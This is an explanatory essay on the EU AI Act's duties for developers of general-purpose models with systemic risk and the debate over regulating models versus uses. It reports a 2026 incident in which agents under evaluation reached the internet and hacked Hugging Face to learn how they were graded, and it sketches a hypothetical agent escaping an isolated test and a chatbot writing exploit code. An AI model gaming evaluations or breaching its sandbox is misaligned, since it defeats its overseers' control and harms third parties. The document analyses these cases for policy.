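# Systemic risk from general-purpose AI models and the duties of their developers

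## Two kinds of AI risk in law: risky models and risky uses

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that businesses can build into many different products. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for sorting job applications may all run on the same model. Some of the harm such a model can do depends on the product. For example, unfair treatment of job applicants is a risk in the sorting tool but not in a coding assistant that doesn't process applications. Other harm depends on the model's capabilities, regardless of who uses it.

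The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates risky uses and risky models separately. It classifies AI systems with sensitive purposes as "high-risk" and places duties on the businesses that supply them and the organisations that use them. The most capable general-purpose models are classified as models "with systemic risk", and the duties fall on the companies that developed them. The two labels are easy to confuse but rest on different tests, and much of the argument over AI regulation is about whether the law needs both.

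### From a model to its users

A model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers (its parameters) that training has adjusted until the model turns inputs, such as a question or a page of code, into useful outputs. The file does nothing on its own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Recital 97*, part of the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", before it becomes an AI system. A system is a working product or service with an interface and a purpose. A deployment is an organisation's use of a system in its own work.

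Suppose a developer trains a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a recruitment tool that reads CVs and ranks candidates. A supermarket chain licenses the tool and uses it to decide which applicants for warehouse jobs get an interview. Under the definitions in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the developer is the "provider" of the model, the software firm is a "downstream provider" and the supermarket is the "deployer". The value chain runs from the developer through the software firm and the supermarket to the applicants. One company can hold several positions in it. A developer that puts its own model into its own chatbot has the duties for models and, where they apply, the duties for systems.

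Suppose that a stranger with a grudge opens an account with the same developer and asks the model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. The stranger does not need the recruitment tool, and neither the software firm nor the supermarket knows what he is doing. Developers can release models through programming interfaces (APIs), in software libraries, as downloads or even as physical copies, and each of these gives access to people whom no product designer had in mind. The stranger is probably not even a deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes anyone who uses a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Even if he were, someone already committing a serious crime is unlikely to comply with a deployer's duties.

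### What intended purpose picks out

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under existing EU safety law, if that law already requires an outside body to check the product. Medical devices and machinery are the usual examples. The second covers uses listed in Annex III to the Act. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the draft Act, summarises the listed areas as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and democratic processes.

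Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

Under this test, hiring tools that run on the same model could be classified differently. In its guidance page on *Employment*, the European Commission treats a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters as high-risk. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task and has no influence on who gets the job. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the high-risk category because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees it. The exemptions do not apply to Annex III systems that profile people, which are always high-risk.

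Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor could not avoid the high-risk category by staying vague about its system's purpose. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. Under the draft, users can also become providers. If the supermarket dropped the recruitment tool and had an ordinary chatbot rank its applicants, it could take on the provider's obligations, because it would have given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose.

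The high-risk category is broad, but it still doesn't cover the stranger who uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network. Providers market recruitment tools for recruitment, but none markets a chatbot for attacking hospitals. The Act calls what the stranger does "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. Adding network attacks to Annex III would change little, since the classification would still apply only to systems whose providers intended them for such attacks. If lawmakers instead widened "intended purpose" to cover anything people might foreseeably do with a system, every capable general-purpose assistant would be high-risk, and the category would no longer separate a tool that ranks candidates from one that books their interviews.

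The AI Act deals with this by classifying some models directly. Its rules on systems depend on the context of use, whereas its rules on models apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use", as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, puts it. Side by side, the categories look like this:

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
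|---|---|---|
| Object of classification | A working system | A model, whatever anyone builds on it |
| Place in the Act | Article 6, Annexes I and III | Articles 3(63) to 3(65) and Article 51 |
| Test | The use that the system's provider intends | Abilities at the level of the most advanced models, or a Commission decision that the model is equivalent |
| Who carries the duties | The system's provider and its deployers | The model's developer |
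| In the running example | Ranking job applicants | Helping a stranger attack a network |
| Start of the rules | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025 |

### Systemic risk, phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

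Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can count. To be systemic under Article 3(65), a risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning it must come from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. If a user could get the same dangerous help from an ordinary search engine, the risk is not specific to the model. As developers release better models, the level that counts as most advanced rises, and the Commission expects the set of covered models to change with it.

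The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", which means its effect must be large enough to matter at the scale of the EU. A problem for a single customer would not be enough. The reference to the market is odd in a definition that also has to cover weapons and sabotage, but it probably reflects the Act's legal basis. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the original proposal relies primarily on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU pass measures for its internal market.

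That impact can arise from the models' "reach", meaning roughly how many people and businesses they affect, or from negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A foreseeable negative effect is enough, even if no harm has occurred yet and nobody intended it. For high-risk systems, by contrast, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which does not include foreseeable misuse.

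Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A model's abilities and flaws can pass into every product that downstream developers build on it, and reach everyone who gets access. If the software firm sets up its recruitment tool badly, the damage is limited to that firm's customers, whereas a model's skill at finding ways into computer networks may be available through thousands of unrelated products.

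In the European Commission's text of the Act's preamble, *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk, including offensive cyber capabilities, lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons, unintended loss of control over a model, and models that copy themselves. The network attack clearly fits this list, at least if the model gives more help than weaker ones do. The recital also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, which could cover the job applicants. If one model carried a bias into many employers' hiring tools, the bias would spread along the value chain as Article 3(65) describes. A developer could reply that unfair CV ranking is hardly specific to the most advanced models, and the Article's wording gives that reply reasonable support. The two categories therefore overlap, and how broadly to read the definition of systemic risk is disputed.

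Classification is simpler than the definition. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above a set amount of training compute, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. No regulator has to prove a particular danger first. In law, a model "with systemic risk" is therefore a model with certain abilities, and one of the developer's duties is then to find out which dangers follow from them.

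### How the rules on models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained none of this. Its memorandum based high-risk classification on intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation", and confined Annex III to a limited number of systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. This approach makes sense for a toy or a machine tool, because the manufacturer knows what the product is for, but it is a poor fit for a model that can translate, write code and rank CVs.

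National governments were the first to try to fill the gap, acting through the Council of the EU, whose rotating presidency drafts compromises. In May 2022 the member states discussed a French draft that defined general-purpose AI systems, as the news service Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. That December, ministers adopted the final version as their common position, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

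The Council proposed extending the existing high-risk category to general-purpose systems. A system that might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt for such systems within 18 months. In applying them, "intended purpose" would be read as "possible use". Providers could opt out by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, but the exclusion had to be in good faith and was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. These rules would have covered the developer behind the recruitment tool, but not obviously the developer whose model helped the stranger, because the duties still depended on whether a possible use was on the Act's lists of high-risk uses.

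BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach and had not been in the Commission's draft.

The "ChatGPT frenzy" to which Kretschmer and colleagues attribute the new categories cannot explain why the Council adopted them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months after the French draft and twelve days after the member states' ambassadors had unanimously approved the Council's final text. The explanation fits the European Parliament much better, since Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Curreli, *AI Act enters the final phase of adoption process*).

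Parliament regulated the model itself. Its text introduced the term "foundation model" for a model "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that a new Article 28b placed obligations on the providers of such models but not on their users. Developers would have had to mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they could not mitigate. The main departure from the 2021 design was that these duties did not depend on any high-risk use downstream.

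Opposition grew over the autumn. In September 2023, fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe urged the negotiators to regulate high-risk applications of these models rather than the underlying technology. The talks stalled on 10 November. That day, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against Parliament's approach. *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that members of Parliament walked out of a meeting with the Council after member states asked to exempt foundation models.

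Italy, France and Germany set out their case that month in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They held that the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", and that untested rules would hold back European companies in global competition. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation", under which each developer would have to publish a model card, a standard sheet describing the model's capabilities, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could check the cards. No sanctions would apply at first, but lawmakers could add some later if developers repeatedly broke their codes of conduct and did not correct the breaches. The governments also rejected any two-tier scheme with stricter rules for the strongest models.

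This position was about where danger comes from, and it did not reject all rules. It does contain a tension, though. Under the same paper's proposal, the codes would ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", but there would be little reason to secure the model if all the risk lay in applications.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, favoured a tiered approach, with some rules for every foundation model and stricter ones for those with high impact. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on foundation models during a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December 2023. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the agreement was close to a Commission proposal for a compromise between Spain's tiers and the three governments' codes of conduct. Agence Europe reported that negotiators agreed on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December,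 with an exemption for open-source models except those posing systemic risk.

*Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), a Council summary reposted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, described high-impact models as having capabilities and performance "well above the average". *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the Council's announcement, listed the rules for models "that can cause systemic risk in the future" first among the changes to the Commission's proposal. The Act's final text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

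Parliament got binding duties on developers, but the demanding ones apply only to the top tier. The three governments lost the argument over tiers but kept more of their position than it might seem. Most developers mainly have to provide documentation, which is fairly similar to a model card, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance.

The bargain settled what the Act contains, but not who was right. When the recruitment tool treats applicants unfairly, a business has chosen the product and its stated purpose, and few people object to giving that business duties. When the stranger gets into the hospital's network, there may be no such business, only the stranger and the company that trained the model. Should that company owe duties for harm that nobody designed any particular product to cause?

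## The case for regulating uses rather than models

Many technologists, investors and legal scholars think the law should regulate what people do with AI, and should regulate the models themselves rarely or not at all. On this view, a supermarket that uses AI in hiring is responsible for how it hires, and a stranger who uses AI to commit a break-in is responsible for the break-in. The company that trained the model owes little more than any toolmaker does.

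On his blog, Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, who argues that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm, just as the developer of a "web browser, calculator, or word processor" cannot. Howard would regulate applications instead, especially in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

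The position rests on four independent claims: that a general tool has no level of risk until somebody uses it, that its maker cannot foresee or control its uses, that duties on the tool fall hardest on small and open developers, and that existing law already covers harmful uses.

### Whether a general tool has a level of risk

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful defence of regulating by use. Older systems built for a single job, such as scoring tenants, borrowers or job applicants, raise much the same questions about fairness and transparency in each field, so lawmakers can write one set of rules for all of them. A general-purpose model can score applicants too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code. These uses raise different concerns, such as unsuitable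 material in the stories and security holes in the code. A rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use worrying, so lawmakers have little to work with except technical facts such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be broad but "shallow in substance".

Rules tied to a technique also encourage evasion. EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. This gave them crops with the traits they wanted, but Wang and colleagues note that these crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. An AI developer could similarly try to build a model with the same abilities as a regulated one while staying under a legal threshold.

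The case for regulating uses is convincing for hiring, because nobody can say how unfair a model will be to warehouse applicants without knowing what the software firm asked it to do with their CVs. It is less convincing for misuse by strangers. A regulator can estimate how many people will misuse a painkiller without knowing which ones, and a model that millions of people can reach likewise carries some risk of misuse before any particular person logs in. The size of that risk depends partly on things outside the model, such as how well hospitals protect their networks, but some risk still seems to exist before the model is put to any particular use.

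### The email and the attachment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument, about what a model can know. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they contend that safety depends largely on the context in which somebody uses a model, and that a person with bad intentions can withhold that context from the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. Suppose the stranger wants to get into the hospital's network this way. He asks a chatbot for a short, polite message reminding a payroll clerk that a project deadline is this afternoon and that she needs to open the attached document. The model writes the message, which contains nothing malicious and resembles those that real project managers routinely send. The stranger then adds the malicious attachment,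 which the model never receives.

If the developer trained the model to refuse the stranger's request, the model would also have to refuse the project manager's, because the two are identical word for word. It would then have to refuse most other requests for ordinary email.

Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks, where a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules, are potentially fixable. But in the phishing case the model has followed its rules, and better training would not help. They find the same problem in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself, and in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong where an attack reaches its target, such as email scanners and lists of blocked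 web addresses in the case of phishing.

They allow some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful no matter who asks for it, so models should refuse to produce it. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell whether the person depicted has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a developer to make its model refuse to generate any nude images.

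That correction is important, even though it appears in a footnote. The model has no more information about consent than about the attachment, so missing context can't be what separates the two cases. They differ in how much innocent work would be blocked by refusing everybody, which is an enormous amount for emails and fairly little for nudes. That is the practical question for any dangerous kind of request. Requests for working attack code against a hospital's servers fall somewhere in the middle, because the people hospitals pay to test their security make them too.

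*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply by Cullen (2024), similarly argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that training models to refuse or testing them for misuse is useless.

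### Foreseeing and controlling what users do

Courts generally limit liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen, and the developer of a general-purpose model is far removed from the eventual harm. Wang and colleagues point out that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes organised over the phone, or laptop makers for crimes planned on laptops.

Bronwyn Howell (2024), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI developers to carmakers in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*. A carmaker must take care that its cars are safe for transport. Howell imagines a law that made the company liable for failing to anticipate that a suicide bomber would drive one into a crowded market. The company could protect itself only by keeping control of every car it sold. Howell thinks the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047, a bill that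 the governor later vetoed, put AI developers in roughly this position.

That overstates what the AI Act demands. It requires developers of the most capable models to look for serious risks and reduce them, which is much less than answering for every crime a customer commits. Howard's remark has the same weakness. No developer can guarantee harmless use, but carmakers can't guarantee that nobody will crash either, and the law still requires them to fit working brakes. A developer also doesn't have to predict the stranger, his grudge or his choice of hospital to know that a model skilled at finding security flaws will attract people who want to break into computer systems.

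The impossibility of listing every use can also be an argument for regulating models. Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can count the applications of a tool like ChatGPT. He took this as a reason to regulate the model, at least for the more extreme risks, because going after the uses would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole". If developers can't foresee every use, legislators can't either. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls for continuous evaluation in real use, because no test can show in advance what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to be able to carry out that evaluation, and often it will be the developer.

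### Hammers, word processors and hosted models

The case for regulating uses relies heavily on comparisons with ordinary tools. The best known in American policy circles come from Matt Perault of a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, including AI companies, and stands to gain if developers face fewer duties. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how hammers are made. Congress likewise put no burdens on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data over the internet, and left websites and users responsible for what they did with it.

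Two past cases give this argument some support. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. In both cases, the early rule targeted the tool and would have caught many innocent people.

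AI models are like word processors in that both have a huge range of lawful uses, and any harmful intention usually belongs to the user. The comparison is weaker when the developer runs the model itself. Unlike a hammer, which the buyer takes home, a hosted chatbot processes each request on computers that the developer owns or rents.

| | Word processor on the user's computer | Open-weight model | Model hosted by its developer |
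|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The user | Anyone with a copy | The developer |
| Can the maker observe the use? | Usually not | Not on other people's machines | Yes, by monitoring requests |
| Can the maker cut off a user? | Rarely | No | Yes, by closing the account |
| Can the maker change it later? | Through updates the user installs | Not copies that others hold | Yes, for everyone at once |
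| What it contributes | Layout and spelling | Drafting, code and technical advice | The same |

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor described the ability to monitor requests as a notable potential safety advantage of hosted models. They considered spotting misuse afterwards a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. The email to the payroll clerk reveals nothing by itself, but an investigator can check the account's other requests. If the same person also asked for a copy of the hospital's login page and advice on deleting server logs, the email looks suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suggested that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They cautioned that there was little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

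Perault's internet example has the same problem. TCP/IP is a published standard that no single company operates, whereas a company that hosts a model is more like an email provider, which can scan messages and close a spammer's account. Wang and colleagues sympathize with toolmakers, but they also say that developers can still control what they release and should not be exempt from responsibility for downstream harm.

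The last row of the table describes a separate weakness, which also applies to open-weight models. A word processor doesn't help its user decide what to write, whereas a capable model can supply skill the user lacks. Makers of ordinary tools have rarely had to consider customers who get expertise along with the tool.

### Who bears the cost

Perault argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with complicated rules, while startups can't. Startups that want to build models already need vast computing power and scarce talent. If lawmakers add compliance costs, he expects fewer startups to compete and consumers to have less choice. Howard goes further, arguing that if the law makes creators of general-purpose tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create them.

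How much this matters depends on whom the rules cover. Wang and colleagues describe a market in which a few companies supply the models that everyone else builds on, and a law confined to those companies would not apply to most startups. Rules on uses cover many small businesses. In the recruitment example, they would apply to the software firm and to every employer that buys its tool. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post on the blog Hyperdimensional, argues that regulating only by use or risk "may sound more market-friendly" but often has a far broader scope.

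Developers that publish their models' parameters have a better complaint. Howell argues that if the law requires a developer to monitor how people use its model and to shut it down in an emergency, the developer can never give up control of it. Publishing the parameters gives up both powers, so for these developers the requirement would amount to a ban on publishing. Limiting the rules to large companies would not remove this objection, because large companies publish models too.

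### Duties on the firm that adapts the model

If the developer is the wrong target, someone else must carry the duties. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a concrete proposal in November 2022 in response to the Council's plan for general-purpose systems. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) argues that the plan would not work because good design by the developer cannot guarantee that a model will be accurate or unbiased in someone else's product, or settle whether anyone should build that product at all.

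Engler would require any developer selling its model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The software firm behind the recruitment tool could then examine its own copy, remove parts of it and test it on as many CVs as it liked. An API, by contrast, limits how far the firm can alter the model and discourages extensive testing by charging for each batch of data. In return for the model, the software firm would take on all the regulatory responsibility.

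Engler's proposal deals well with the recruitment tool, though it still begins with a duty on the developer to hand over the model. It also conflicts with the case for monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor value hosted access because it lets the developer watch for misuse, while Engler wants models to leave the developer's servers, after which only the new holder could watch for it.

Engler conceded that his proposal would not prevent what he called "proliferation harms", which come from a model's mere existence and availability, and would probably make them mildly worse. His main examples were deepfake pornography and disinformation. He did not think any model-level measure could prevent these harms, and looked to content moderation on online platforms instead.

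Wang and colleagues allow more exceptions. They would accept rules based on a technology's technical properties as a last resort, when rules aimed at uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. One of their examples is nuclear safety, where contamination can be so severe and irreversible that nobody wants to wait for it to happen before regulating. They see a similar case for acting early against AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of.

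Even where Wang and colleagues would consider rules on models, they would have regulators study the whole chain of steps that leads to the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, and a government can screen orders for dangerous materials or license the researchers who handle them. But the risks for which they would consider rules on models are largely those the AI Act's preamble lists as systemic. Their paper is therefore a strong argument against regulating models to make hiring fairer, but a much weaker one against the Act's top tier.

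### Existing law and the incidents of 2026

Perault also doubts that most harmful uses need new law. Laws against fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive business practices apply whether or not the offender used AI. He would spend money on enforcement, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in health care and still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

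Regulating uses works well when the law can find a business to hold responsible, as it can with the supermarket. Breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime too, but prosecution comes only after the hospital has lost its systems, and only if the police can identify the stranger.

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested the case for regulating uses. Hundreds of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI was the only user, so no customer had misused the agents and no employer or hospital had chosen a sensitive purpose for them.

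A supporter of use-based rules can answer that this makes OpenAI responsible as a user. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a similar argument in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, saying that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general and four attorneys general acting individually. The FTC enforces general consumer protection law, which fits Perault's claim that existing powers reach AI.

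However, an inquiry does not establish liability. Nguyen and colleagues worry that talk of "rogue" agents will give the company a defence by drawing attention to the software's behaviour and away from management's decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to clarify that companies are liable, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

The two have also changed their minds on some points. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet. They now say that this framework paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. In 2024 they described the marginal risk from open models that help find software vulnerabilities as low,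 but by September 2026 they considered AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk.

They still do not propose licensing models or restricting their release. In their May essay they accepted voluntary testing before release as a modest step, mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. Since they expect capable models to remain widely available, they put more faith in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. For the hospital, that would mean help finding and fixing its weak points. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. The May essay acknowledges a drawback, which is that resilience needs many agencies and institutions to work together, and the US federal government is not known for coordinating well.

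They now want more from AI companies than Howard's comparison would suggest. They propose standards for how the companies govern themselves, partly to make sure that staff adopt the known techniques for controlling agents. These standards would apply while a company was still testing a model, before it had any customers. The standards fit the principle of regulating what people do with AI because they concern the company's conduct, but they include a duty to keep the model from escaping during testing, which the developer of a word processor doesn't have.

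## The case for duties on developers of the most capable models

Supporters of duties on developers can accept that the law should regulate most AI by its use. They make an exception for a few models whose abilities could contribute to harm on a very large scale. They want the company that trains such a model to look for dangerous abilities and take precautions, regardless of what products other firms build with it.

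### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training a model for general ability also produces abilities that nobody chose and nobody fully knows in advance.
2. Some of these abilities can contribute to very large harm.
3. In some cases, no regulated deployer stands between the model and the harm.
4. The developer can test, alter or withhold the model before others can.
5. Some harm is too large or lasting for anyone to put right afterwards.

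The developer of such a model should therefore have a legal duty to find out what it can do and to take reasonable precautions against very large harm.

Nobody fully knows what a new model can do, so somebody has to investigate. The argument applies only to models that could cause very large harm, not to every program with surprising features. Duties on deployers such as employers and hospitals may not be enough, because a regulated deployer doesn't always stand between a model and the harm it could cause. The argument places these duties on the developer, rather than others in the value chain, because the developer controls the model early on. Courts can't always repair the harm, so the law shouldn't rely only on making the company pay afterward.

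All five premises are factual, but the conclusion is about what a company ought to do, so the argument also depends on a moral principle, roughly that anyone who can prevent grave harm to others without an unreasonable burden should do so. Hardly anyone rejects this principle in the abstract, but people disagree about how much burden is reasonable. Someone who accepts all five premises could still think that a particular duty is too burdensome.

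### The three problems of *Frontier AI Regulation*

Much of the argument's present form comes from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and OpenAI presents the paper as a company publication on its website (OpenAI, *Frontier AI regulation*, 2023). They defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They excluded narrow models, such as one built to search for toxic molecules. They thought more targeted rules would suit such a model better because its developer intends the danger or can at least foresee it.

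They described three problems. The first, unexpected capabilities, is the source of the premise about unknown abilities. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the premise doesn't depend on them, because a general-purpose model might be good at far more tasks than anyone can test. Users also add abilities after release, for instance by training the model further on specialised data, connecting it to a search engine or finding better ways to phrase a request.

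The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably stop people from using a released model to do harm. Users find ways around trained refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that whether a model's output does harm can depend almost entirely on circumstances the developer can't see while building the model. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point a year later with their phishing example, and concluded that most defences belong outside the model. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that developers should assess a model's risks before deciding how widely to release it.

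The third problem is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, which means many more people can misuse such a model than could build it. Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites. By the time a developer sees how people use a model, it may no longer control the model.

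Anderljung and colleagues proposed setting safety standards, requiring companies to register and report so that regulators could see what they were building, and enforcing the rules, possibly through licences. Developers would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the results, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Licences could also protect the companies that already hold them, and some of the proposal's authors work for leading developers. This is a reason to be wary of licensing, but it doesn't make the premises false.

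In 2023 they thought that models already in use did not yet appear to have abilities this dangerous, so they were arguing about the next generation, which has since arrived. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

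### Three routes from a model to harm

The most direct challenge to regulation by use is the premise that no regulated deployer stands between the model and the harm. How well that premise holds depends on how the harm comes about.

The simplest route is deliberate misuse by an outsider. Suppose the stranger with a grudge finds out which program the hospital uses for remote logins. The program's code is public, so he pastes it into a chatbot and asks it to look for mistakes. The model finds a flaw that the program's makers missed, and when he asks, it writes code to exploit the flaw. He runs that code from his own computer and locks the hospital out of its patient records.

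The hospital and the makers of the login program may both have duties to keep their systems secure, but neither can repair a flaw it doesn't know about. A legal duty on the stranger would probably not have stopped him, since he already intended to break the law. That leaves the developer, the only company that dealt with him before the attack, which could have tested the model for this skill, reserved the skill for customers whose identity it had checked, or closed his account. Anderljung and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they warned against relying on rules for "easily identifiable users in a relatively small set of safety-critical sectors", a group that does not include criminals and hostile governments.

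The second route needs no malicious person. A developer tests how well a new agent finds security flaws by giving it puzzles on an isolated computer and instructing it to stay there. Training rewarded the agent for high scores, which are only part of what the developer wanted. The agent finds a gap in the barrier, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's computers to get the answers.

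OpenAI's agents did something close to this in the summer of 2026. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says the incident met three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the agents had a goal their makers did not intend, they were able to pursue it, and they had the opportunity. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses does not include testing an agent.

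An opponent can fairly reply that the law could simply require OpenAI, as the operator, to run secure tests. The panel partly agrees, since the immediate lesson it draws is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But it worries more that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, which they may pursue secretly. If so, customers who use the agents will face the same problem. A retailer that uses one to tidy its stock records hasn't chosen a sensitive purpose and usually can't retrain the model.

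How much the incident shows about loss of control depends on how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues, writing months earlier, used it only for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities to do this. The UN panel includes any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people managed to stop can therefore matter a great deal under the panel's definition without meeting the stricter one.

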